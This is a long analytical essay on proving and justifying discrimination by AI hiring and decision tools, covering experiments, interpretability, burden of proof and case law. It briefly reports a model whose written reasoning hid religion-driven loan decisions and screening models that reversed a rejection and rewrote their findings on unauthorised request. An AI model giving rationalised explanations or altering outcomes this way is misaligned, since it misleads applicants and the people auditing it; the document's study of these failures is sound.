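*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula predicted whether people under arrest would miss court or commit new crimes, and recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge received the recommendation in randomly selected hearings. Because the researchers could calculate it for the other hearings too, they could see how often the judge would have agreed with it anyway.

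| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge disagreed with the formula | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation moved some decisions towards the formula but hardly changed the overall use of cash bail. An earlier analysis of the trial's preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the recommendation widened an existing gap between men and women, though it had no substantial effect on racial differences. The formula used neither gender nor names, so a name test on it would have found nothing, but showing its output may still have affected men and women differently.

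The effect of AI advice on human decisions varies between settings. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on judges in *Man and machine* and concluded that AI advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In hiring, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* that showing evaluators the AI's scores closed a gap that otherwise disadvantaged women. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from language models altered the decisions of people screening CVs. So a court can't assume either that recruiters corrected a biased score or that they followed it.

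*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups than for others. Even if the scores show no gap between groups, recruiters who trust a low score for a Black applicant but overrule the same score for a white one will create a disparity that appears only when they see the scores.

The main drawback is that this test needs many applicants. In the example, the tester would need about 1,900 people in each of four groups (Black and white applicants, with and without scores) before the four-point effect equalled two standard deviations. With 100 in each group, one standard deviation would be nearly nine points. A small employer could run a name test on thousands of invented applications but would never have enough real applicants for this test.

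Recruiters who see scores for some applicants may also learn the model's preferences and apply them to applicants whose scores they don't see. In a separate experiment, Aka and colleagues avoided this by keeping each recruiter in one condition throughout, but a difference between conditions might then partly reflect differences between the recruiters. Using many recruiters reduces that risk.

### What interpretability can and can't explain

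None of these tests explains why the model treats the groups differently. An explanation could still help a court decide, for example, whether the discrimination was direct or indirect, or what to change. In 2026, experts can offer three main kinds of explanation: the model's own written reasoning, scores for how much each input mattered, and maps of the calculation inside the network.

Written reasoning is the easiest to read, but it can rationalise a decision that something else caused. In one example, Arcuschin and colleagues changed only a sentence about a loan applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. The written reason for the rejection was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, while the reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from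 minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

Someone with access to the system can also influence its reasoning. Roy and colleagues sent screening models unauthorised requests to change a candidate's outcome. In one case the model reversed a rejection and changed its finding on the same CV from not meeting the requirements to meeting them. A recruiter could therefore obtain both the result they wanted and a justification for it.

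Attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, give each input feature a share of the credit for the output. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), they can give very different answers for nearly identical inputs, even when the model's prediction stays the same. The paper also says that anyone who challenges such an explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends these methods but reports a study in which they produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

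Attributions can also disagree even when every calculation is correct. In the earlier example, a model can get the same racial information from employment dates or postcodes. The gap is ten points if the model is given either or both, and three if it is given neither.

| Question | Employment dates | Postcodes |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the gap fall if we remove only this detail? | 0 points | 0 points |
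| How much does it rise if we add this detail when the other is absent? | 7 points | 7 points |
| What is the average of the two? | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

The average is the *Shapley value*, which SHAP is based on. The retailer's expert could truthfully report that employment dates contribute nothing, while the claimant's expert could truthfully report that they contribute seven points. A court should ask which comparison produced each number.

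Maps of the calculation seem more promising because they describe what happens inside the network. Researchers look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and then try to work out what each piece computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this method gives a single answer. They trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1, and it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

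Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, and the usual criteria did not distinguish between them. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network, though it fell when a network had to learn several tasks. These were toy networks, and nobody can make the same exhaustive check on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues also point out that several explanations may be acceptable for predicting or controlling a model's behaviour. But a judge deciding whether a model relied on race needs more than prediction or control if two equally good explanations disagree on that question.

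The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked what would happen if competent analysts used interpretability to produce this evidence for regulators. He analysed how a small language model, GPT-2 small, performs one grammatical task, using thousands of combinations of published settings. A fixed procedure turned each resulting circuit into a statement for the documentation. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the network's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

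The circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, so they were not meaningless. But even with the most influential setting fixed, 59% of pairs still disagreed. Mahale did not test larger models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also found that small changes in data or settings produced vastly different circuits, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes stability guarantees to address this.

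This instability lets a party choose the explanation that best suits its case. A provider could try many reasonable settings and file the result that makes race look least important, and a claimant could do the same to make race look most important. If a court admits such evidence, it should require the experts to fix their settings in advance or report the results for all reasonable settings.

### Reducing a bias without fully explaining it

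Karvonen and Marks used interpretability to reduce the gaps in four open-weight models' hiring decisions. They edited the models' internal calculations without working out how those calculations led to a decision.

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Karvonen and Marks recorded the activations for texts that signalled a Black person and for texts that signalled a white one. After some rescaling, the difference between the two averages gave a direction *u* in the space of activations that was associated with race. Whenever the model processed an application, they changed each activation *v* as follows:

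> v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here *⟨v, u⟩* measures how far the activation *v* points along the race direction *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction. The edit moves every activation to that midpoint along the race direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and in settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

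The edit also reduced the gap between candidates linked to historically Black colleges and those linked to the other colleges, although the data used to find the direction had nothing to do with those colleges. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and not just responding to its prestige, which would be useful evidence of direct discrimination in a UK court. A gap that remained after the edit might come from something unrelated to race, such as the weight the models give to long experience, or from another representation of race that the edit missed.

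Comparing the edited model's decisions with the original's is a black-box test that anyone can run. The evidence is convincing because the gap shrank, and it would remain convincing even if researchers later disagreed about what the direction represents. However, making the edit requires access to the model's parameters, which usually only the provider has unless the model is open-weight.

### What a court can infer

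The name test and the tests of the system's use answer different questions, so their results can legitimately differ:

| Does changing the name change outcomes? | Does using the system widen the gap? | Reasonable inference |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Evidence for both direct and indirect discrimination, though the name may explain only part of the gap |
| No | Yes | The causal link that an indirect claim needs; the model may respond to other details, or people may use its scores unevenly |
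| Yes | No | The model responds to the signal, so individuals may have direct claims, but it has not worsened the group's overall position |
| No | No | Little support for either claim, if the tests were sensitive enough to find an effect |

A retailer that relies on a finding of no effect should have to show that its test could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the sensitivity of their own tests by planting artificial disparities in some of the data. They reliably recovered the larger disparities but not the smallest.

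Interpretability evidence is most useful for suggesting further tests. If an attribution method points to employment gaps, the expert can remove them from the applications and see whether the disparity shrinks. If it does, the court has evidence about the mechanism that doesn't depend on trusting the attribution. Under Lady Hale's approach, however, a measured effect still counts even if the explanation for it sounds innocent.

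### When only one side can run the test

Outsiders can run name tests on an open-weight model, or on one that anybody can pay to use. But they usually won't know the retailer's instructions, cut-off or model version, and Karvonen and Marks showed that a few lines of company description can create a gap. Only the retailer can hide scores from its own recruiters or let a random sample of applicants bypass the model. If the model runs on the provider's computers, the provider may be the only one that can restore the version that rejected a particular applicant.

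The party with access to the system should run a test that both sides' experts have designed. The experts should agree in advance on the applications, the number of runs, the size of effect that matters and how to analyse the results. The retailer and provider also need to keep the model version, instructions, settings, applications and scores. Without those records, nobody can repeat the original decisions, and a test of the current model may provide little evidence about last year's rejections.

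A hidden-score test is also limited to measuring how recruiters behave now. They may behave differently once they know about the lawsuit, and last year's recruiters may have left. To assess past decisions, the court may have to combine the results of rerunning the old applications through the system with any records of how closely recruiters followed the scores.

The claimant should not automatically lose because these experiments are missing. The law requires proof that the practice probably caused the disadvantage, but that proof need not be an experiment. If the software automatically rejected everyone below a cut-off, the logs and selection rates may be enough. The experiments matter most when recruiters made the final decision. If the retailer could have hidden the scores from a sample of its recruiters but never did, it has a weak basis for insisting that they would have made the same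 choices without them.

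## Shifting the burden of proof to the deployer

A court has to decide a case even when the evidence leaves a factual question open, and the burden of proof determines who loses when that happens. In a civil case, the party with the burden must show that its account is more likely true than not, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This rule decides few disputes when both sides can find out what happened, but it may decide many about opaque systems, where some questions have no available answer.

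### What makes the burden move

Take the version of the retailer's process in which software rejects everyone who scores below 70. A claim would go through four steps:

1. The applicant proves that the cut-off excluded a larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants for the same jobs, and that it excluded this applicant too.
2. The judge asks whether those facts would be enough if the retailer offered nothing in reply. If they would not, the claim fails.
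3. If they would, the retailer can attack them, for instance by showing that the figures mix different jobs. Or it can accept them and justify the cut-off.
4. If the evidence on justification is evenly balanced, because one expert finds that high scorers make better shop staff and another equally convincing expert finds that they do not, the retailer loses.

Legal systems differ on how much the applicant must prove before the retailer has to answer. Under Title VII, the claimant must "demonstrate" that a practice causes a disparate impact, and the employer must then "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The statute defines "demonstrate" to mean both producing evidence and persuading the court. An employer accused of intentional discrimination only has to state a lawful reason, such as a low score, and the claimant must then persuade the court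 that the real reason was discrimination.

Under section 136 of the UK's Equality Act, if there are facts from which a court "could decide, in the absence of any other explanation", that a breach occurred, it must find one unless the defendant shows otherwise. The claimant still has to prove those facts. In *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had repeatedly applied for other jobs at the company, which did not call as witnesses any of the people who had turned him down. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal did not have to count their absence against Royal Mail. By the same reasoning, the burden of proof does not automatically shift to a retailer that sends no witness to explain its model.

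EU law has the wording most generous to claimants. In *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination*, written for the Council of Europe in 2025, Raphaële Xenidis quotes the rule shared by all the equality directives she lists on the point. Once the claimant establishes "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination took place, the defendant must prove that there was no breach.

The difference matters most when the causal link is uncertain. Suppose recruiters saw the scores but made the final decisions, and the evidence is evenly balanced on whether they followed the scores. A US claimant loses, because the claimant must prove causation. An EU judge could presume discrimination from the racial gap and the recruiters' access to the scores, and the retailer would then have to prove that the scores made no difference. UK law is probably closer to the American position. In *Dziedziak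 v Future Electronics* (2012), Mr Justice Langstaff said that the claimant must establish the practice, the disadvantage to the group and the disadvantage to the claimant before the employer has to justify the practice.

| | Claimant first establishes | Defendant then proves | Even evidence on the causal link | Even evidence on justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | The practice causes the disparity | Job-relatedness and business necessity | Claimant loses | Defendant loses |
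| Equality Act | The practice, the group's disadvantage and the claimant's own | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Claimant probably loses | Defendant loses |
| EU directives | Facts that allow a court to presume discrimination | That there was no breach | Defendant loses, once the presumption has arisen | Defendant loses |

### Danfoss: a pay system the workers could not see into

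The EU rule grew partly out of a dispute at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. The company paid everyone in a pay grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Employees saw only their total pay and did not know how the company had applied the criteria to them. The law report, ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), describes the criteria as "known only to employer".

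The employees' union collected figures on 157 workers from 1982 to 1986. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The union could not say which pay supplement produced the gap, or whether any did so unfairly. A Danish arbitration board asked the EU's Court of Justice what each side had to prove.

The Court ruled in October 1989 that the employer had to prove its pay practice was not discriminatory. According to a summary by a Czech government department, Odbor kompatibility s právem ES, the Court reasoned that when a pay system lacks transparency, an individual employee can show only a difference in averages, and requiring more would deprive her of effective legal protection. The burden therefore shifts to the employer if the system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows, across a relatively large number of employees, that women's average pay is lower than men's.

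The Court said that, to discharge the burden, Danfoss would have to explain how it had applied each criterion, which would force it to make its pay system transparent. If supplements for the quality of work systematically favoured men, the company must have misapplied the criterion, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. Danfoss could justify rewarding flexibility or training by showing that it mattered for the employee's particular duties.

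An employer did not have to justify rewarding length of service, which the European Court of Justice thought came with experience. The Court revisited that exception in *Case C-17/05* (2006), brought by Bernadette Cadman, a British health and safety inspector. It kept the general rule but required a justification if an employee produced evidence that raised serious doubts about whether longer service improved performance in the job.

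Under later cases, employers could not justify a pay gap merely by showing that each step leading to it was fair. In *Enderby* (1993), a speech therapist's employer said that her profession's lower pay came from separate negotiations, each free of bias. The European Court of Justice held that this was not enough to justify the difference. A retailer could face the same problem if it showed that each part of its screening software was fair when tested alone but could not justify the combined result.

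### Does it matter that the employer cannot see in either?

Danfoss knew, or could have found out, why it paid each person what it did, but nobody knows why the retailer's model gives an applicant a particular score. The retailer could therefore argue that *Danfoss* is about secrecy. Shifting the burden of proof makes a party disclose information it holds, but it cannot produce an explanation that nobody has.

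However, the Court based its ruling on what the employee could prove, and the employer's ignorance does not make an applicant's case any easier to prove. A later case about piece rates at a porcelain factory, *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri* (1995), supports this reading. The Court held that a difference in average piecework pay is not normally enough, since some people produce more than others. But the employer might have to bear the burden if it was "not possible to identify the factors" behind the rates that determined the variable part of pay. The Court did not limit this to factors that the employer was hiding.

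The retailer can also meet the burden without explaining the model. It can show that the gap disappears among applicants for the same jobs, that recruiters ignored the scores, or that the scores predict good work well enough to justify the gap. It can prepare for the burden by buying a system it can test. Excusing the retailer because it doesn't understand its system would reward it for buying the least understandable one on the market.

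So opacity to the employer should count, but the analogy with Danfoss is limited. The workers there were in the same pay grades, so the figures already compared people whose work was supposed to be of equal value. Job applicants have not been sorted this way, so the burden of proof should not shift to the deployer until the claimant has at least compared applicants for the same jobs.

### What claimants can find out

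Even a generous rule for shifting the burden does not help someone who has no figures. Equinet (2019), the European network of equality bodies, notes in its handbook on equal pay that workers in countries where pay information is restricted may not know that they earn less than colleagues. Xenidis adds that AI creates what Milano and Prunkl call "epistemic fragmentation", in which each person receives a separate automated decision and cannot easily compare it with anyone else's. Researchers in several countries also told her that courts sometimes demand a lot of evidence before shifting the burden.

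US claimants can obtain the employer's records before trial, and UK claimants can ask a tribunal to order disclosure. Some European systems give claimants much less access, and the Court of Justice has declined to create a general right to information.

Patrick Kelly, a teacher, applied for a master's degree in social work at University College Dublin in 2002. He believed he was better qualified than the least qualified woman admitted, and he asked to see the other applications. In *Kelly* (C-104/10, 2011), the Court held that the directive on the burden of proof did not entitle him to see them. It added that a refusal to disclose could undermine the directive's purpose, and left the Irish court to decide whether this refusal did.

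In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), Galina Meister, an engineer born in Russia, twice answered a German company's advertisements for a software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else or why. The Court again found no right to the information, but said that a complete refusal to disclose it could be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination. It also pointed to the company's failure to interview her even though it did not dispute her expertise.

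A rejected applicant could therefore ask the retailer for selection rates by race and, if it doesn't provide them, cite its silence as evidence. *Meister* does not say how much weight that silence carries, and it is harder to draw an inference against a retailer that never collected the figures than against one that refuses to release them. But if courts drew an inference only against the retailer that refuses, employers would have a reason to stop collecting them. A 2023 EU directive on pay, which member states had to implement by June 2026, avoids this problem for employers that breach certain transparency duties. Such an employer must prove that it did not discriminate, unless the breach was manifestly unintentional and minor.

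Claimants can wait a long time for a deployer to hand over a model, as a French case about welfare payments shows. Fifteen organisations have challenged the family benefits agency's use of a risk score to choose whom to investigate for fraud. The agency replaced the model in January 2026. That month, La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights group leading the case, asked for the previous version, which was in use at the time of the decision it is challenging. The agency had not replied when the group filed its next submission to the court.

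### The right to an explanation

Since 2025, Europeans have had another way to obtain evidence. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because a credit scoring firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the firm invoked trade secrecy. The information it did give her described her credit as very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which Xenidis describes, the Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A firm cannot meet this duty by supplying a formula, because few people could understand it, and it cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the firm's interests against the claimant's.

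In its ruling, the Court said that it may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. A black-box test can show this even for a neural network whose workings nobody can explain, for instance by rerunning the application with one more year of experience.

Such an answer could help an applicant find a suspicious pattern, though it would not reveal how the model treats Black applicants as a group. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court had earlier read this phrase broadly to include producing a credit score on which a lender "draws strongly". A decision by a recruiter who actually reads every application may still fall outside the right.

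### Facebook's job advertisements

In 2025, two equality bodies applied the burden of proof to an opaque system, using evidence that outsiders had gathered without access to it. Global Witness, a campaign group, paid Facebook to show real job advertisements with neutral pictures and wording, and let Facebook's delivery algorithm choose which users saw them.

In the UK version of the test, men made up 96% of those who saw an advertisement for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses, according to Global Witness. Men made up 75% of the audience for a pilot's job, and women 77% for a psychologist's. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, then complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that they submitted results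 from several countries, including the Netherlands, in which men were 90.9% of those who saw advertisements for jobs such as mechanic and women 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher.

These percentages are shares of the audience that saw the advertisement, so we have to compare them with the shares of men and women who could have seen it. If equal numbers of men and women use Facebook, a woman was about a tenth as likely as a man to see the mechanic's job (9.1 ÷ 90.9). If 60% of users were men, she would still have been only 15% as likely, and no plausible mix of users would explain the gap.

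Some gaps of this kind have innocent explanations. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that an advertisement for science and technology careers reached more men because other advertisers were paying more to reach women. This competition could have contributed to the result for mechanics, but it would also have pushed advertisements for preschool teachers towards men, and those went mostly to women.

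Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In an interview in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann said Meta had accepted at the hearing that the algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. Meta had said publicly that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, but this did not answer the complaint, which was about what the algorithm does after the advertiser has finished.

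On 18 February 2025 the Institute found indirect discrimination on grounds of gender. The complainants' lawyers summarise its reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*. The tests raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found, but it had not shown that it did either. The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, but the Institute made no finding of it.

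France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and so discriminates indirectly, according to the translation in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The wording is odd, since it sounds like a description of direct discrimination. If gender is an input, the complainants could have argued direct discrimination too.

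The French body gave Meta three months to act. Meta rejected the decision, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Like the French decision, the Dutch one is not legally binding, but a court would have to take it into account, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Anadolu Ajansı covered both decisions again in October 2026 and reported no court ruling on either, so courts have yet to test the two bodies' approach to the burden of proof.

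Meta could at least have produced better evidence if it had any, because it runs the algorithm and holds the data. It had also built a system to reduce disparities in the delivery of US housing advertisements after settling with the Justice Department in 2022. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) assesses that system.

### Deployers that bought the system

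The retailer is in a weaker position than Meta because it depends on a provider for much of its evidence. South Wales Police had the same difficulty in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the facial recognition case mentioned earlier. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, argued that the force had not properly considered whether the software might make more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, which it regarded as commercially confidential.

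The Court of Appeal thought the manufacturer's position understandable but ruled that it did not help the police. The force had a "non-delegable" duty to consider equality, and it had never tried to verify, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. Bridges won this point without clear evidence that the software was biased.

That duty binds public bodies, so it does not apply to the retailer. But the provider's confidentiality would help the retailer even less in an indirect discrimination claim, because the retailer must prove justification and cannot rely on a document it is unable to produce. The Dutch institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, tells employers that they are responsible if an algorithm they use discriminates, even by accident.

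A retailer might try to pass the risk to the provider through an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover the retailer's losses. The applicant could still sue the retailer, and the indemnity may be worth little if the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees. US law may also limit what the retailer can recover. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII could not make a union that shared responsibility contribute to what the employer owed. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a developer recover from its architect its losses over flats that were inaccessible to disabled people. The court reasoned that owners who could pass on the whole loss would have less reason to comply. Other courts might treat a contract with a software provider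 differently, but an employer cannot count on that.

Contract terms that secure evidence are more useful. The retailer can require the provider to keep each version of the model, give warning before an update, let the retailer's experts run tests, and hand over results for the retailer's own applicants.

### What the AI Act and Connecticut add

The EU's AI Act treats most AI used to screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 26 requires deployers of such systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell the provider about risks. Deployers must also inform workers before using the system in the workplace, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A claimant could use these logs to trace who scored below the cut-off, but six months is short for a dispute like Mobley's, which covers applications since 2020.

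These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act does not shift the burden of proof in discrimination claims. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made some facts easier to presume.

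Connecticut has ruled out a related defence, that the computer was responsible. Section 13 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), in force since 1 October, provides that using automated technology to make or materially influence an employment decision "shall not be a defense" to a complaint that an employer discriminated. The claimant must still prove a case first, and existing defences remain, so an employer can still argue that its software selects for something the job requires.

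The same section lets a court or the state's human rights commission consider an employer's efforts to test for bias, including how good and recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. A retailer can use evidence that it tested carefully and fixed a problem, but if it found a gap and carried on, the test results are evidence against it. An employer that avoids testing for fear of what it might find would have little to offer once the burden moved.

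From October 2027, employers in Connecticut must also give applicants written notice before an automated tool contributes substantially to a decision. The notice must name the product and describe the data it uses and how it assesses them. Applicants like those in the Workday case would then know which software had scored them. Providers must give employers the information needed for these notices and can take over the notice duties by contract, but the Act does not let them take over the employer's liability for discrimination in the same way.

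But the information duty covers only what employers need for the notices, not selection rates by race or the results of bias tests. Anyone may withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so and on what basis. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the notice rules.

### Answering for what only the provider could know

Deployers can reasonably object to bearing this burden. The provider chose the training data, can restore old versions and may have results from hundreds of employers, while the retailer has only a contract and the scores. Making the retailer prove its case seems to punish it for someone else's ignorance or secrecy, and it may not even have known there was anything to investigate. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that indirect discrimination can remain hidden from the organisation as well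 as the victim.

The reply is that the retailer has to answer for the system's effect on its own applicants and for its reasons for using it, but does not have to prove what only the provider could know. It can count whom it selects, hide scores from some of its recruiters and check whether people with high scores turn out to be good at the job. The Home Office lacked this last kind of evidence in *Essop*. The retailer also chose the product and could have refused to buy it without access to test results. The applicant had no such choice and would bear the uncertainty if the retailer did not.

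This reply works better for a national chain than for a shop that hires ten people a year. A small employer cannot negotiate terms with a large software company and has too few applicants to run these checks. It could commission a study with other customers or rely on one from the provider, but results pooled across employers may not hold for its own jobs. The provider is often the only party that could do the checks properly. If courts accept Mobley's theory that a provider can be liable as the employers' agent, claimants will be able to shift the burden of proof to the company that has the data.

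## Justifying a system that nobody can explain

Once the burden of proof has moved to the retailer, it needs a good enough reason for using a model that rejects more Black applicants than white ones. The obvious defence is that high scorers make better shop staff. The retailer may be able to prove this by tracking how well its hires perform, but neither it nor the provider can explain why the scores predict good work. European and American courts test this defence differently.

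### What proportionality requires

The European test comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), a case about a German department store group that excluded part-time staff from its occupational pension because it wanted to employ as few of them as possible. The exclusion affected far more women than men. The European Court of Justice held that the employer could justify it if its aim met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and the means were appropriate and necessary.

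The same court spelled out the test in *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company had put the meters in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, in Bulgaria, on pylons six to seven metres high, where residents could hardly read them. In other districts the meters were less than two metres up. The company said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this as a legitimate aim. If the practice turned out to be indirect discrimination, the national court would then have to consider four things:

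1. Was the tampering real, and was there still a major risk of it some 25 years later? The company could not just say that this was "common knowledge".
2. Did high meters help to prevent it? The Court thought they probably did.
3. Would another suitable measure do less harm? Bulgaria's equality body said that other electricity companies had returned their meters to a normal height and used different techniques.
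4. Even if nothing else worked as well, was the harm out of proportion to the aim?

The Court came close to answering the last question itself. The practice stigmatised the whole district, although most people there had done nothing wrong, and it stopped residents from checking their bills. The company later agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height before the Bulgarian court gave judgment, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

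The UK Supreme Court explained what counts as a proportionate means in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012, published by Employment Cases Update). Mr Homer, a 62-year-old legal adviser, could not reach the top grade without a law degree, which would have taken him at least four years of part-time study. He was due to retire at 65. Lady Hale held that a measure must be both appropriate to its aim and reasonably necessary to achieve it. The tribunal must itself weigh the employer's need against the harm to the affected group, so it is not enough that a reasonable employer might think the measure justified.

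She also considered the employer's aims separately, since a degree requirement might help to recruit new advisers but do nothing to keep experienced ones. The case went back to the employment tribunal, which found the employer's actions unjustified (Brightmine, 2012). By her reasoning, a study showing that the retailer's model picks good new shop assistants would not justify using it to choose managers.

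None of this requires the retailer to explain the model, though its ignorance makes some parts of the defence harder:

| What the retailer must show | Evidence it can collect without a mechanism | Where the missing mechanism hurts |
|---|---|---|
| A real need | Numbers of applications, staff turnover, cost of bad hires | Nowhere |
| A model that serves the need | Later performance of people with different scores | It is harder to know whether the result will hold for new applicants |
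| No suitable, less harmful measure | Trials of other models, cut-offs and ordinary screening | It is harder to know which changes to try |
| Harm in proportion to the benefit | Size of the improvement in hiring and size of the disparity | The model may be using race indirectly, which would make the harm more serious |

In *CHEZ*, the Court held it against the company that the high meters affected people who had never tampered with anything. A model that scores applicants by how people with similar CVs turned out also rejects some applicants because of what others did. Every hiring criterion generalises to some extent, and a low score does not stigmatise anyone as the high meters did, so *CHEZ* would not rule out all such models. But a European court could find that the retailer must stop using a model even after finding that it works and that nothing else works as well.

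### Business necessity and the validation study

Title VII defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity". Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that courts were "all over the map" on how strictly to apply them. Some required a "manifest relationship" between the trait and the job, while others required a significant correlation with job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that a rational connection to a valid business purpose is enough.

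Employers usually try to meet the test with a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to rescind, recognise three kinds:

- *Content validity* means that the test is a sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- *Construct validity* means that the test measures a trait, such as honesty, that matters for the job.
- *Criterion-related validity* means that scores predict, or correlate with, a measure of performance.

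A model that reads CVs does not sample the work, so Barocas and Selbst concluded that its user would need construct or criterion-related validity. Of these, only criterion-related validity is within easy reach of an employer that cannot explain its model. The retailer would choose a measure of performance, collect the scores and later performance of a group of staff, and calculate the correlation *r* between them, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. To test whether chance could have produced it, an analyst calculates:

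> t = r√(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

Here *n* is the number of staff, and a *t* of about 2 meets the Guidelines' usual 5% standard. A correlation of 0.2 just passes with 100 staff, but with 10,000 staff so does a correlation of 0.02, which is almost useless. If scores and performance follow bell curves and an employer hires the higher-scoring half of applicants, a correlation of 0.02 means that 50.6% of those hired would be above-average workers, compared with 50% from a lottery. A correlation of 0.2 would raise that to about 56%.

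*Jones v. City of Boston* let claimants rely on a disparity that was statistically significant but small. If courts also let employers rely on small but statistically significant effects, a large company could justify a real disparity with a trivial benefit. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes replacing significance tests with a flexible reasonableness test, and asking whether a model rests on a proper analysis of what the job involves. Even without that analysis, a court could ask how many better hires the model produces.

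Another problem is that if the retailer rejects everyone who scores below 70, it never sees how those people would have performed. A study of its staff may show that applicants scoring 90 do better than those scoring 75, but it cannot show that those scoring 65 would do worse than either. The retailer could find out by hiring some applicants without regard to their scores. For example, it could hire from the random tenth of applications that bypass the model in a test of its effect on the racial gap, so that the same experiment could provide evidence for both sides.

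### A correlation on each side

The applicant can prove that the cut-off excludes more Black applicants but cannot say why they score lower. The retailer likewise cannot say why high scorers do better work, though it can prove that they do. If the law lets the applicant succeed without an explanation, it seems one-sided to reject the retailer's study for lacking one. Tobia points out in *Disparate Statistics* that statistics are crucial at every stage of a US claim, including the employer's defence.

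The retailer has less to prove about causation, because it needs to show only that the scores predict good work, while the applicant must prove that the cut-off causes the exclusion. But the applicant's claim concerns what the model has already done, whereas the retailer's defence assumes that the scores will keep predicting performance for people it has not yet hired. Without an explanation of why the scores predict performance, the retailer has only the past record to support that assumption.

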